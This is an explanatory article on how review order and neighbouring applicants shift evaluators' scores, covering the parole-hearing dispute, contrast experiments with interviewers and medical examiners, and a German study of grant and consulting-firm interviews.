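# How review order and neighbouring applicants change scores in applicant screening

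## What it means for a score to depend on the order of review

Universities, employers and scholarship programmes mostly assess applicants one at a time, through interviews or written files, so almost every applicant is scored by someone who has just scored somebody else. An order effect is a change in an applicant's score caused by when the evaluator saw the applicant, or by who else the evaluator saw around the same time, rather than by the applicant's quality. Psychologists have looked for such effects in laboratory experiments since the 1970s, and economists have since looked for them in records of real selection. *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2024) uses some 37,000 German admission and hiring interviews. Where decisions depend on a fixed cut-off score, a shift of half a point can change the outcome for an applicant near the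 cut-off.

### One applicant on four days

Suppose an applicant, Vera, deserves a 6 on a ten-point scale. An evaluator interviews her and four other candidates in one day and perceives everyone's quality without error. Any gap between Vera's score and a 6 therefore comes from the rule the evaluator uses to turn quality into a score. Four such rules follow, with invented numbers.

Under a contrast rule, the evaluator moves Vera's score away from the previous applicant's score by a quarter of the gap between them. Under a balancing rule, the evaluator thinks a day's scores should average 6, and shifts all five by the same amount to reach that average. Under a drift rule, standards tighten through the day, and each applicant loses 0.2 points for every earlier interview. Under a last-place rule, only the final applicant's score changes, rising by half a point.

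| Day (quality of the five applicants in order, Vera in bold) | Contrast | Balancing | Drift | Last-place bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: 4, 8, **6**, 7, 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.6 | 6 |
| Tuesday: 8, 4, **6**, 7, 5 | 6.5 | 6 | 5.6 | 6 |
| Wednesday: 8, 7, 5, 4, **6** | 6.5 | 6 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Thursday: 9, 4, **6**, 8, 8 | 6.5 | 5 | 5.6 | 6 |

On Monday and Tuesday, Vera is reviewed third among the same five applicants. The two ahead of her swap places, so on Monday she follows an applicant with a score of 8 and on Tuesday one with a 4. Only the contrast rule changes her score between the two days, by a full point. On Wednesday the group is the same and she still follows the applicant with the 4, but she is reviewed last, so drift lowers her score and the last-place bonus raises it. On Thursday she is third again and follows an applicant with a 4, but the group is stronger, and only the balancing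 evaluator gives her a lower score.

The effects of the immediate neighbour, the whole batch and position are therefore separate questions, though they are seldom easy to separate in real data. Suppose that on Tuesday an 8 replaces the 4 immediately before Vera and nobody else changes. The day's average rises by 0.8, so the balancing evaluator takes 0.8 points off Vera. The evaluator never compared her with her neighbour, but a researcher who recorded only the previous applicant's quality would report contrast.

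Using the German admission interviews, Radbruch and Schiprowski test whether the person immediately before an applicant affects the applicant's score more than any other member of the batch does. To hold the rest of the batch constant, they use a regression that includes the applicant's own quality, the quality of the person in one chosen slot, the average quality of everyone else in the sequence, and the applicant's place in it. They repeat the regression for every slot, up to eleven before the applicant and eleven after.

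### Contrast, primacy and related terms

A contrast effect moves a judgment away from a comparison case, so an applicant scores lower after a strong applicant and higher after a weak one. Assimilation moves the judgment towards the comparison case, so an assimilating evaluator would give Vera more than a 6 on Monday. The same evaluator could show both effects. In the memory model that Radbruch and Schiprowski adapt, people can also anchor on the standard they remember, and a small difference from that standard may then lead to assimilation while a large one leads to contrast. They leave anchoring out of their main version, reasoning that selectors are trying to tell candidates apart.

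A position effect is a change in score caused by an applicant's place in the sequence, regardless of who the neighbouring applicants are. Among applicants of equal quality, primacy means higher scores for those who come first or early, and recency means higher scores for those who come last or late. Neither term specifies a cause. Primacy would result if evaluators tightened their standards as they went, or if an interviewer had energy for only the first few conversations. In *Order Bias in Sequential Presentation*, a study of university entrance interviews in South Korea, Kim and Park (2024) note that earlier researchers found recency both when evaluators scored after each performance and when they scored everyone at the end. Fading memory of the early performers therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

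Autocorrelation is the correlation between one evaluator's successive decisions. Suppose an evaluator says yes to 40% of applicants overall, to 34% of those who follow a yes and to 44% of those who follow a no. The autocorrelation is −0.10, the difference between the last two rates. Calculating it requires only the list of decisions, but it cannot identify a cause. Contrast, narrow bracketing (the habit of treating one day's batch as if it had to match the spread of the whole pool) and the gambler's fallacy (the mistaken belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely next) all push it below zero. Pooling evaluators pushes it up. If a generous and a harsh interviewer's decisions go into one file, yes tends to follow yes even though the sequence influences neither of them.

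In what follows, "primacy" and "recency" refer to the order of applicants. Much of the older psychology on these effects concerns the order of facts about a single person. An interviewer who reads about a candidate's prize before the failed exam, for example, might form a different opinion from one who reads about the exam first. Findings about how one impression forms do not carry over to how the impression of one person affects the judgment of another. An interviewer could give too much weight to the opening minutes of every interview and still favour whichever candidate comes last.

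### What a study has to establish

If stronger applicants tend to come early, early scores will be higher even when reviewers judge everyone accurately. Researchers therefore look for a random order, or at least one that nobody with an interest in the outcome could have arranged. At the university that Kim and Park studied, candidates had to arrive within a fixed window, and only after it closed did the university randomly assign them to groups and to places within each group. The two economists found no significant relation between place in the sequence and birth month, the only personal detail the university would release. This is weak evidence that the order was random, since anyone manipulating it would be unlikely to do so by birth month, so confidence in the order rests mostly on the assignment procedure.

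Even when the order is random, a link between position and score may reflect real differences in performance. At the Queen Elisabeth Competition, a contest for classical musicians, performers on the closing night tended to rank about one place higher than those on the opening night, although the order was random. Kim and Park point out that the orchestra had improved by then and that a previously unpublished piece had become familiar. The later players may therefore have ranked higher because they sounded better.

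To study neighbour and batch effects, a researcher also has to know how good the other applicants were. The evaluator's own scores are a poor guide because they already contain any distortion under study. For example, the applicant before Vera may have received a high mark because the previous candidate was weak. Evaluators may also revise earlier marks, so Vera's interview can change her predecessor's mark. Radbruch and Schiprowski instead use a third-party assessment, the average of the ratings that two other evaluators independently gave the same applicant. Those evaluators had seen different people beforehand, so the first evaluator's sequence did not distort their ratings.

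Even then, arithmetic alone can produce something that looks like contrast, because applicants cannot be their own neighbours. Suppose three applicants of quality 4, 6 and 8 are put in random order. The strongest applicant's potential neighbours average 5 and the weakest's average 7, so better applicants tend to have worse neighbours before any judging begins. In a batch of *n* applicants, the correlation between the qualities of two randomly chosen members is −1/(*n* − 1), or −0.5 for three applicants and about −0.09 for twelve. This matters because researchers cannot measure quality perfectly. In comparisons within a batch, the part of Vera's quality that their measure misses can be mistaken for an effect of her neighbour. When Radbruch and Schiprowski test whether the order was random, one of their corrections is to hold constant the average quality of the other applicants in the pool.

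Comparing each decision with the evaluator's own average, an obvious way to allow for generous and harsh evaluators, can also make independent decisions appear to depend on earlier ones. Suppose evaluators see three applicants each and decide by tossing a coin. Among those who say yes exactly once, the decision after a yes is always a no. The decision after a no is a yes half the time, because the yes is equally likely to come first, second or third. The autocorrelation is strongly negative even though the tosses are independent, because once the average of such a short series is fixed, each decision limits what the remaining ones can be.

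Economists call this Nickell bias, and it shrinks as the series gets longer. Radbruch and Schiprowski's estimates became more negative when they added a separate baseline for every evaluator, as expected from this bias. For hiring sequences of only three interviews, they measure an evaluator's generosity over all the interviews that evaluator conducted in the same year. Kim and Park instead correct for the bias by working with changes from one score to the next, which cancels out an interviewer's constant generosity. They also use scores from further back in the sequence as stand-ins for the most recent one.

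### The Israeli parole study and its critics

The most famous claim about position comes from parole hearings, and the dispute over it is almost entirely about how the cases were ordered. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges over 50 days, most of them on requests for parole. Two food breaks split each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the share returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions wear judges down until they choose the easiest option, leaving the prisoner where he is.

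Nobody had randomised the cases, but Danziger and colleagues argued that the order was as good as random because it depended on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, the lawyers could not watch the proceedings, and the judge chose when to eat without knowing which case came next. The researchers also found no sign that anyone had deliberately ordered the cases by offence, time served or previous imprisonment.

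Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same journal later that year. They had interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a panel judge, and learned that the board tried to finish one prison's cases before a break and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. These prisoners win less often, so the rate of favourable rulings would fall towards the break even if the judges never tired. The original authors answered that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation. The legal scholar Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, finds this reply vague. The reply omitted whether the control made the effect smaller, and the evidence that prison of origin did not matter covered only five of the 50 days.

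A subtler problem is that a session's time limit can make favourable rulings rarer towards its end, even when the cases queue in random order. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated an unbiased judge who hears 10,000 randomly ordered cases in one-hour sessions, where 36% of the cases deserve a favourable ruling. Any case that would overrun the hour moves to the start of the next session. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases would still fit, against 46% of the unfavourable ones, so about 13% of the cases heard at that point end in a favourable ruling. The postponed cases are more often favourable, so they raise the rate at the start of the next session. Over a session, the simulated rate of favourable rulings falls from about 45% to near zero.

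The simulated judge needs some hint of how long the next case will take, but according to the original account, the real judges had none. Glöckner thinks the amount of paper or the presence of a lawyer might have given them one. He also ran a version without foresight, in which the judge stops once the time is up, and the slope disappeared. It returned when he let successive rulings correlate slightly and, as in the original analysis, dropped the last 5% of cases in each session. Long cases are the most likely to hit the time limit, so dropping those cases removes more yeses than noes. The resulting drop was about 15 percentage points.

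Glöckner says his mechanism explains only part of the pattern. He credits it with a drop of 15 to 45 points, and it does not explain the high rate at the very start of the day, since a board would rarely carry a case over to another date. He also objects to the size of the reported effect. A fall from 65% to 5% is a standardised difference of 1.96, more than twice the conventional threshold for a large effect, whereas a joint replication of mental depletion by 23 laboratories found 0.04.

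*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the original study, analysed 804 new rulings from the same setting and found a weaker decline in the parole rate, from about 60% to about 30%. Each later place in the order lowered a prisoner's chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points on average. Of twelve characteristics checked, only the presence of a lawyer varied with place, and the decline appeared among prisoners with and without one. The decline also remained when each session's last cases were removed. Early cases did not take more time than late ones, contrary to what Glöckner's account implies. Some of the difference between the two studies may come from how they count postponements, which become more common late in a session. The 2011 analysis treated them as refusals, while the main 2025 analysis leaves them out.

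The new figures are better evidence than the old, but no researcher controlled the order of cases. One way to check for hidden differences between early and late cases is to compare their later outcomes. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, a study of bank credit decisions in which an electronic system set the sequence, includes a test of whether loan repayment varied with the time of day. In the parole data, the later outcome did vary: prisoners were about one percentage point more likely to return to prison for each place later in the order. Meier and colleagues interpret this as harm from longer imprisonment. The same pattern would appear if riskier prisoners tended to come later, which would also give judges reason to refuse them more often. Meier and colleagues calculate that hidden differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to explain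 the decline away, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

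## Experiments on contrast with the previous applicant

In an experiment the researcher sets the order of applicants, so the doubts about hidden ordering in the parole data do not apply. Most experiments on contrast present the target applicant in a recording or a fixed written file, so that every judge assesses the same material, and vary only the applicants the judge sees first. If judges score the target lower after seeing strong applicants than after seeing weak ones, the difference cannot be due to anything the target did.

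### Job applicants on paper and on videotape

*Enkele aspekte in verband met Onderhoudvoering* (Fick, 1978), a South African review of research on interviewing, cites work from 1963 in which seeing weak candidates before good ones led to more acceptances. Hakel, Ohnesorge and Dunnette (1970) examined whether interviewers' evaluations of a résumé depended on the qualifications of the applicants immediately before it.

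Wexley, Yukl, Kovacs and Sanders (1972) switched to videotaped interviews, using a design that influenced later experiments and that Mills (2004) describes in detail in *The Contrast Effect in a Competency Based Situational Interview*. Each participant watched interviews with two applicants of the same standard (high, average or low) and then rated a third, who was also high, average or low. The experiment had eight conditions because it left out an average applicant following two average ones. The earlier interviews explained 80% of the variance in ratings when the third applicant was average, but only 1% or 2% when the third applicant was high or low.

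The average applicant followed either two strong applicants or two weak ones, so the comparison is between two groups of judges. If two groups of equal size have averages *d* standard deviations apart, group membership explains *d*²/(*d*² + 4) of the variance, so a share of 80% requires *d* = 4. With a gap that wide, almost every judge who had watched weak applicants would give the average applicant a higher rating than almost any judge who had watched strong ones. Later experiments have found far smaller effects.

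Landy and Bates re-examined contrast effects in 1973 and called for research on real selection decisions. Three decades later, Mills knew of no data on such decisions except his own.

In *Contrast effect in the interview*, Schuh (1978) used judges who hire for a living. He showed 120 employment interviewers and 180 managers videotaped interviews with four MBA applicants for a management trainee post, and they gave each applicant one of two verdicts. The target applicant came after the other three. Contrast explained 3.7% of the variance in verdicts on the target, a little under half the 8.7% explained by the applicants' own quality. The figure for contrast was 6.5% when Schuh averaged over the three earlier applicants.

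### Why the estimates range from 1% to 80%

An effect that explains a small share of variance can still matter a good deal to an applicant. The share depends on how far the effect moved the scores and also on everything else that made them differ. When judges can only accept or reject, even a large shift explains little of the variance. Suppose 60% of judges accept an applicant who follows weak candidates, and 40% accept the same applicant after strong ones. The order of review has changed the applicant's chances by 20 percentage points, yet it explains only 4% of the variance in verdicts, about what Schuh found.

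However, the type of scale cannot explain the whole difference between Schuh's result and the 80%, because judges whose ratings were four standard deviations apart would also have split almost completely on a yes-or-no question.

Wexley and colleagues used the same method for high, average and low target applicants, and the contrast effect was large only for the average one. A plausible reason is that an average applicant's score can move in either direction, while an excellent applicant's score is already near the top of the scale and judges can recognise excellence without a comparison. Contrast would then most affect applicants near the cut-off.

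The effect of the choice of judges is harder to assess. Mills objects that laboratory studies have usually relied on students, and he cites two earlier studies in which experienced assessors seemed more resistant to contrast. Schuh's smaller effect among professionals fits this, but he also used a different scale and a longer sequence than the 1972 experiment, so experience may not explain the difference. The longer sequence could itself have weakened the effect. Schuh attributes the weaker effect on his final applicant to adaptation, in which judges adjust to the range of candidates as they see more of them. Judges who have seen only two earlier interviews, both excellent or both poor, have little chance to do that.

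Judges who know more about the job may also rely less on the previous applicant as a standard, but the evidence for this is indirect. Fick cites research from 1973 in which interviewers with more information about the job agreed with one another more. We would expect higher agreement if they were applying a common standard, but it does not show that the contrast effect was smaller.

### Doctors rating trainees

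The best evidence on expert judges comes from medical education, where senior doctors routinely watch junior doctors examine patients and grade their performance. Peter Yeates, Kevin Eva and colleagues ran the first of a series of experiments on contrast in 2011. The University of British Columbia, where Eva was a professor, described the method in *Examiners tend to grade relative to work already seen* (2012). Doctors in England and Wales who trained younger colleagues graded videos of first-year doctors whose performances were scripted to be good, borderline or poor.

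In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022), 20 doctors first scored three good performances and 21 first scored three poor ones. All 41 then scored the same three borderline videos on a six-point scale. The average was 2.7 among doctors who had seen good performances and 3.4 among those who had seen poor ones. The first group gave the borderline videos a failing score 55% of the time and a clear pass about 8% of the time, compared with 24% and about 40% in the second group. Contrast accounted for 24% of the variance, more than the 18% due to the doctors' general severity or generosity.

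Yeates, O'Neill and colleagues (2013), in *'You're certainly relatively competent'*, showed consultants (senior hospital doctors) the same videos in one of two orders. Those who watched from best to worst gave an average score of 2.97, compared with 3.50 for those who watched from worst to best. A steady tightening of standards would not produce this gap, because it would lower both averages equally. The gap was significant for good performances as well as borderline ones, a wider range than the 1972 interview experiment would suggest.

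Yeates and colleagues also asked the consultants to estimate what percentage of other first-year doctors would do better on the same task, to test whether thinking about typical performance would weaken the influence of the last few videos. It did not. The group that had started with the best performances thought 57% of first-year doctors would do better, and the other group thought 43% would. How confident the consultants felt in their ratings was unrelated to how strongly the order affected them.

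Both experiments compared one influenced group with another, so they cannot show whether strong predecessors lower a score, weak ones raise it, or both. *Relatively speaking* (Yeates, Cardell and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 61 clinicians, who watched good, borderline and poor performances in varied orders. A good performance received 4.36 when no other performance had influenced the assessor, and 5.01 straight after a poor one. A borderline performance received 3.55 without that influence and 2.96 after a good one. A single previous video could therefore raise or lower a score.

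Yeates and colleagues also had the clinicians' written comments coded blind, and found that their tone shifted along with the scores while their content did not. This counts against the idea that contrast arises only when people convert a stable impression into a number, but it leaves open how the impression changes. *Comparatively salient* suggests that the earlier performance may move the assessor's internal scale or may change which aspects of the next performance stand out. Comments that cover the same matters in a harsher tone look more like a shift in the scale, although a coarse classification of content could miss a change of emphasis.

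### Whether extreme sequences exaggerate contrast

All these experiments place a borderline candidate next to someone chosen to be excellent or terrible. Real interviewers seldom see such sequences, because earlier stages of selection remove most weak applicants. At the airline that Mills studied, only about 14% of applicants reached the interview, and the correlation between successive candidates' scores was only −0.11. If contrast grows with the gap between neighbours, experiments that use the widest gaps will overstate the usual effect, even if they measure their own effect perfectly. Under the contrast rule in Vera's example, a predecessor who deserves a 10 lowers her score by a full point, while one who deserves a 7 lowers it by a quarter of a point.

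Yeates, Moreau and Eva (2015), in *Are Examiners' Judgments in OSCE-Style Assessments Influenced by Contrast Effects?*, analysed scores from two real examinations: a British clinical assessment of new doctors and a set of short selection interviews at the University of Alberta. Candidates tended to score lower when the preceding candidates had scored higher. This relation was stronger for the average of the last three candidates' scores than for the last score alone, and preceding scores explained up to 11% of the variance. The relation persisted after examiners had judged several people, which suggests that experience within a session does not remove it.

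These data are weaker evidence of cause than the experiments, because nobody controlled the candidates' quality. The arithmetic problem with neighbours also applies here, and it is worse for an average of several. In a randomly ordered batch of twelve, a candidate's quality correlates at about −0.17 with the average quality of the three predecessors, nearly double the correlation with a single predecessor. Comparisons within a batch would therefore show a relation that explains about 3% of the variance even if the examiner were completely fair. Differences in generosity between examiners push the correlation the other way, so the true effect could be larger or smaller than the estimates.

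The 2022 study by Yeates and colleagues controls for quality much better, and it found no contrast. Examiners in a third-year clinical examination at Keele University's medical school scored live students and, in between, videos of other students on a tablet computer. Different examiners scored the same video after different live students, whose performance varied naturally. Stations carried between 6 and 27 points. In the strong condition, the last three students (or fewer, near the start) had scored on average 3.1 points above the video's own standard. In the weak condition, they had scored 3.6 points below it. The videos received 19.5 points after stronger students and 18.9 after weaker ones. This small difference is the opposite of what contrast would produce, and it is well within what chance would produce.

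The comparison uses only 157 scores from 38 examiners, so there could still be a small effect. The reported test implies a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way, which is consistent with a contrast effect of up to 0.8 points. The earlier experiments typically found an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, which would be about 2.2 points in this examination. An effect of that size is hard to reconcile with the data.

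Yeates and colleagues suggest that the students may have been too alike. In the weak condition, the preceding students' average was below the pass mark on only 36% of occasions, and in the strong condition it reached a good standard on only 30%. But unlike in the experiments, examiners had prompts written for each task, knew the correct diagnosis beforehand and had practised scoring videos months earlier. Yeates and colleagues are cautious about attributing the lack of contrast to this guidance, since the examiners still differed widely in how severely they marked. Because the study had both smaller gaps between students and a better scoring guide, we can't tell which of them removed the contrast.

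Contrast can also occur without an arranged run of extremes. In a résumé experiment with randomly assigned characteristics, *Lowering the Playing Field* (Kessler, Low and Shan, 2022) found that employers rated candidates worse immediately after a white man than after women or members of minorities.

Another limitation is that the experiments show that the people seen beforehand can change a score, but not that the last one has any special importance. More moderate sequences would not fix this. Wexley and colleagues showed evaluators two strong or two weak applicants before the target, and the first medical experiment used three good or three poor performances, so in both cases the immediate neighbour was of the same standard as the whole preceding batch. An evaluator who balances a session's scores, as in Vera's example, would produce the same pattern without comparing neighbours. Using a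 single predecessor does not help, because that person is both the neighbour and the entire earlier batch.

### When a strong predecessor raises the score

*Effects of Previous Performance on Evaluations of Present Performance* (Murphy, Balzer and colleagues, 1985) treated assimilation and contrast as competing hypotheses, each with strong theoretical and experimental support. In the first of its two experiments, 82 participants watched three videotaped lectures by the same lecturer. Mills reports that Murphy and colleagues found significant contrast, which disappeared when a day passed between the earlier performances and the one being rated. However, they studied one person's performance over time. A viewer who has seen a lecturer do well may expect another good lecture, and this source of assimilation is absent when the next performer is a stranger.

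Assimilation between strangers is more likely when the evaluator focuses on what they have in common. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, a review of how clinical examiners judge, describes examiners who give too much weight to features that several candidates share. A candidate who follows a good performance may then get a higher grade than deserved. Suppose a strong candidate begins by asking what worries the patient most, and the next candidate does the same. The examiner may take this as a sign that the second candidate is also excellent, even if the rest of the consultation is ordinary.

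Resemblances between consecutive applicants are easier to find when the applicants are close in quality. This fits the memory model that Radbruch and Schiprowski adapt, in which an applicant's score moves towards the previous applicant's quality when the gap between them is small (assimilation) and away from it when the gap is large (contrast). The medical experiments support only the prediction about large gaps. Yeates and colleagues note that contrast was greatest when successive performances differed most, but this does not show that contrast turns into assimilation when the gap is small.

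Ambiguity is the least certain of the proposed conditions. In theory, when evidence can be read in two ways, a fresh memory of a good candidate could lead an evaluator to read it more favourably. Yet in the 1972 experiment, average applicants showed by far the most contrast, though judges presumably felt least sure about them. One reply is that an average applicant isn't necessarily ambiguous. Someone who gives six middling answers is plainly average, whereas someone who gives three excellent answers and three poor ones could be judged either strong or weak.

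Cesare (1985), in *The Relationship Between Response Variability and Interview Contrast Effects*, came close to testing this. Participants rated a series of interview transcripts that always ended with an average applicant, and Cesare varied how uneven that applicant's answers were. Overall, the average applicant scored higher after weak applicants and lower after strong ones. The unevenness of the answers changed the influence of the preceding applicants, but not in the way Cesare had predicted. His results give no reason to expect that an ambiguous applicant will generally benefit from following a strong one.

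It is hard to predict the score of a fairly good applicant who follows a slightly better one. Suppose the applicant deserves a 7 and the predecessor an 8. The difference is small and the two have a lot in common, which favours assimilation, but the predecessor is better, which favours contrast. The table gives the applicant's score under two invented rules. Under the first, the score always moves away from the predecessor's by a quarter of the gap. Under the second, it moves away by the same fraction when the gap is large, but towards the predecessor's by a quarter of the gap when the two are only a point apart.

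| Quality of the previous applicant | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast at every gap | 8 | 7.25 | 6.75 | 6.25 |
| Contrast at large gaps, assimilation at small ones | 8 | 6.75 | 7.25 | 6.25 |

The two rules give the same result after a very weak or very strong predecessor and differ only for predecessors in between, so an experiment that uses only extreme predecessors can't tell them apart. Telling them apart would require showing judges the same recorded applicant after predecessors at many closely spaced levels, which these experiments did not do. The nearest substitute is the Keele examination, where the gaps were more natural and scores moved slightly towards the predecessors, though this could easily be chance. For this applicant, it is most reasonable to expect a shift close to zero, in an unknown direction.

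That expectation also depends on who came before the previous applicant. In the 2015 experiment with 61 clinicians, assessors seemed to contrast a performance with an average of their recent cases. Suppose the last three applicants deserved a 4, a 5 and an 8. Their average is about 5.7, so an evaluator who compares the new applicant with all three would raise her 7 to about 7.3. An evaluator who compares her only with the last one would lower it to 6.75.

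## The previous candidate's effect in German admission and hiring interviews

The experiments do not show whether the previous applicant affects a score more than the rest of the batch does, or whether contrast effects persist when extreme neighbours are not deliberately arranged. Answering either question requires records of many real interviews whose order was not based on applicants' quality. Radbruch and Schiprowski (*The Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) obtained such records from a German study-grant programme and a consulting firm.

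### A grant programme and a consulting firm

The grant pays university students 300 euros a month, plus up to their full living costs if their parents earn little. Candidates are first-year students from the top 2.5% of their school's graduating class, and about 48 of them attend each weekend workshop. The eight evaluators are mostly former grant holders who now work in various professions. Each conducts twelve 35-minute interviews, six on Saturday and six on Sunday. The programme suggests types of question but prescribes none.

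Every candidate has two interviews and leads a group discussion, and three evaluators score these performances from 1 to 10. A score of 8 or more counts as a yes. To win the grant, a candidate needs at least two yeses and a total of 23 points, so one point can decide the outcome. A candidate with scores of 8, 8 and 7 wins the grant. If one evaluator gives her a 7 instead of an 8 because the previous candidate was excellent, she has 22 points and only one yes, and she doesn't get the grant.

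The data cover 14,733 candidates and 29,466 interview ratings from 312 workshops between 2013 and 2017. Radbruch and Schiprowski had to exclude another 36 workshops because nobody had recorded which evaluator each candidate ended up with.

The consulting firm's records cover 8,423 interviews from 2017 to 2022 with about 3,300 candidates for permanent jobs and internships. The evaluators are consultants who have all been trained to interview. They interview throughout the year, usually seeing three candidates a day. They rate analytical, mathematical, leadership and teamwork skills and then give an overall score from 1 to 3, where a 3 recommends hiring. A committee makes the final decision without a fixed cut-off.

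Neither organisation sets a quota for a workshop or an interview day, so evaluators could say yes to all of their candidates or to none. If the number of places were fixed, a strong candidate would rightly reduce everyone else's chances.

The grant programme gives candidates and evaluators identification numbers more or less at random, and a fixed timetable then determines who meets whom and when. The only characteristic the programme considers is gender, which it uses to spread men and women evenly across the discussion groups. At the firm, the personnel department assigns candidates to interviewers and time slots, and tries to give every woman at least one female interviewer.

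Radbruch and Schiprowski found no significant relation between the quality of successive candidates in either organisation. The firm's order is less certain to be random, because a department set it rather than a timetable. But the estimated relation there is slightly positive, and if strong candidates did tend to follow strong ones, that would hide a contrast effect rather than create a false one.

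For the grant analysis, the two economists registered their main hypothesis, definitions and regressions before they obtained the data. They excluded the 2012/13 workshops, which they had already looked at. They did not preregister the hiring analysis, but used the same regressions as far as the shorter sequences allowed.

### The influence of each slot

Written out for the candidate in slot *t*, the regression that Radbruch and Schiprowski repeat for each neighbour is:

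*Y*(*t*) = *β*ₖ · *Q*(*t* + *k*) + *γ* · *Q*(*t*) + *π*ₖ · *M* + controls + error

*Y* is the evaluator's score and *Q* is the third-party assessment, which measures quality. *Q*(*t*) is the candidate's own quality, and *Q*(*t* + *k*) is the quality of the person *k* slots away, with *k* = −1 for the previous candidate and *k* = +1 for the next. *M* is the average quality of everyone else in the evaluator's sequence. The controls are the candidate's and evaluator's characteristics, the candidate's place in the sequence and a separate baseline for each workshop.

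The coefficient *β*ₖ is the change in a candidate's score, in standard deviations, when the person *k* slots away is one standard deviation better. If evaluators only balanced their scores over the weekend, *β*ₖ would be about equally negative for every slot, because an average does not depend on order. If they only contrasted each candidate with the previous one, *β*ₖ would be negative at *k* = −1 and zero everywhere else.

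| Whose quality is one standard deviation higher | Change in the candidate's score, study grant | Change in the candidate's score, consulting firm |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate's own | +0.349 | +0.234 |
| Two before | −0.055 | −0.059 |
| Previous candidate | −0.091 | −0.117 |
| Next candidate | −0.029 | −0.016 |
| Two after | −0.022 | −0.042 |

The grant evaluators seem to do both. Almost every slot has a negative coefficient, and the previous candidate's is three times as large as the average of the others, which is about −0.03. Scores have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so a candidate scores about 0.16 points lower on the ten-point scale when the previous candidate is one standard deviation better. That is about a quarter of what she would lose if her own measured quality were one standard deviation lower.

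To check that it matters which candidate came immediately before, Radbruch and Schiprowski shuffled the order of candidates within each sequence 2,000 times and repeated the analysis. Fewer than one shuffle in 200 gave a result as extreme as the one from the actual order.

Part of that quarter comes from belonging to the same batch, since a strong predecessor also raises the average of the evaluator's other candidates. When the regression holds this average constant, the previous candidate's coefficient shrinks to −0.062, or about 17% of the effect of the current candidate's own quality. This is the additional influence of coming immediately before. The candidate two places earlier has a coefficient of −0.021, and candidates in the other positions have little additional influence.

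At the firm, the previous candidate's quality matters 45% as much as the candidate's own without the control variables, and 50% as much with them. Because most sequences have only three interviews, the firm's regression leaves out *M*, so it does not fully separate the neighbour's effect from the batch's. The next candidate provides a rough check, because balancing a day's scores would make the next candidate matter as much as the previous one. The next candidate's estimated influence is only about a seventh as large and could easily be due to chance.

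### Votes, admissions and job offers

The same pattern appears in the evaluators' yes-or-no votes. In the grant interviews, 39% of candidates who follow a no receive a yes, compared with 33% of those who follow a yes. After adjusting for how the evaluator voted on the other candidates, a yes for the previous candidate still lowers the next one's chance of a yes by about 6 percentage points, from an average of 37%.

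The adjustment compares evaluators who said yes equally often to their other candidates. Suppose two evaluators each interview Vera and eleven other candidates, and each says yes to four of the eleven. One interviews Vera right after saying yes to someone, and the other right after saying no. If order didn't matter, Vera would have the same chance of a yes from both.

At the firm, a yes for the previous candidate lowers the current candidate's chance of a yes by about 13 percentage points, from an average of 31%. This estimate is not quite comparable with the admissions one because it controls for an evaluator's generosity over the year rather than the day, so it would include any tendency to balance scores within a single day. The following candidate has only a small influence on the current candidate's result, which suggests that such balancing adds little.

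At the grant programme, following someone who received a yes harms a candidate about as much as getting an evaluator one standard deviation stricter than average. At the firm, it harms a candidate about as much as getting an evaluator two standard deviations stricter. In both organisations, the effect is about 30% larger than the disadvantage of having school grades in the lower half of the candidate pool.

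Interview order also changes how an evaluator ranks candidates. A candidate interviewed right after one who received a yes drops by an average of 0.4 places among the evaluator's twelve candidates. In an earlier version of the study that used only the grant data, Radbruch and Schiprowski found that such a candidate's chance of receiving the evaluator's best score fell from 15% to about 12%. Adding or subtracting the same number of points for everyone in the batch afterwards could not correct these changes in rank.

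Radbruch and Schiprowski also estimate what share of votes would have gone the other way if successive decisions were not linked. For the grant, the share rises from about 2% among the weakest quarter of candidates to 5% among the strongest. At the firm, it reaches about 10% for candidates of above-average quality. A strong predecessor hurts weak candidates less because most of them would receive a no anyway. The estimates hold the total number of yes votes fixed and exclude any influence of the previous candidate's quality beyond the yes or no that candidate received.

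Each candidate has three assessments, and in two of them she may come right after another candidate. If one of those two predecessors gets a yes, her chance of winning the grant falls by 4.3 percentage points, from an average of 25%. This estimate does not hold the rest of the batch constant. The earlier version, which also controlled for the evaluator's other votes and the candidate's own quality, found a drop of 2.3 points. The smaller figure better isolates the effect of following a successful candidate.

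The article's table and text give slightly different figures for job offers. A yes for one predecessor lowers the chance of an offer, which averages 29%, by 6.9 percentage points in the table and 6.3 in the text. If the two predecessors are on average one standard deviation better in quality, the chance falls by 3.7 points in the table and 3.2 in the text. The 6.9 figure has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so the discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion. With either figure, a yes for one predecessor lowers the average candidate's chance of an offer by more than a fifth.

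### Why later candidates also affect a score

In the grant data, better later candidates lower a candidate's score, even though that candidate's interview is already over. This is probably because the programme tells evaluators to settle their scores only after the last interview. Many write down a provisional score after each conversation and adjust it later. For example, an evaluator might give Vera a provisional 8 on Saturday morning, then change it to a 7 on Sunday afternoon after meeting five candidates who seem clearly better.

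If evaluators revise their scores at the end, that can explain why candidates before and after Vera both affect her score, but they would all have equal weight. In the earlier version of the study, candidates before her had more influence than those after her, even when the immediate predecessor was left out of the average. The coefficients averaged −0.031 for the candidates before her and −0.021 for those after, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Some of the batch's influence therefore seems to arise while the evaluator is still interviewing.

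Evaluators could also have used the revision to undo the effect of the previous candidate, since by then they had seen everyone, but the effect remains in the final scores. Perhaps they remember that Vera seemed a little disappointing but not whom she followed.

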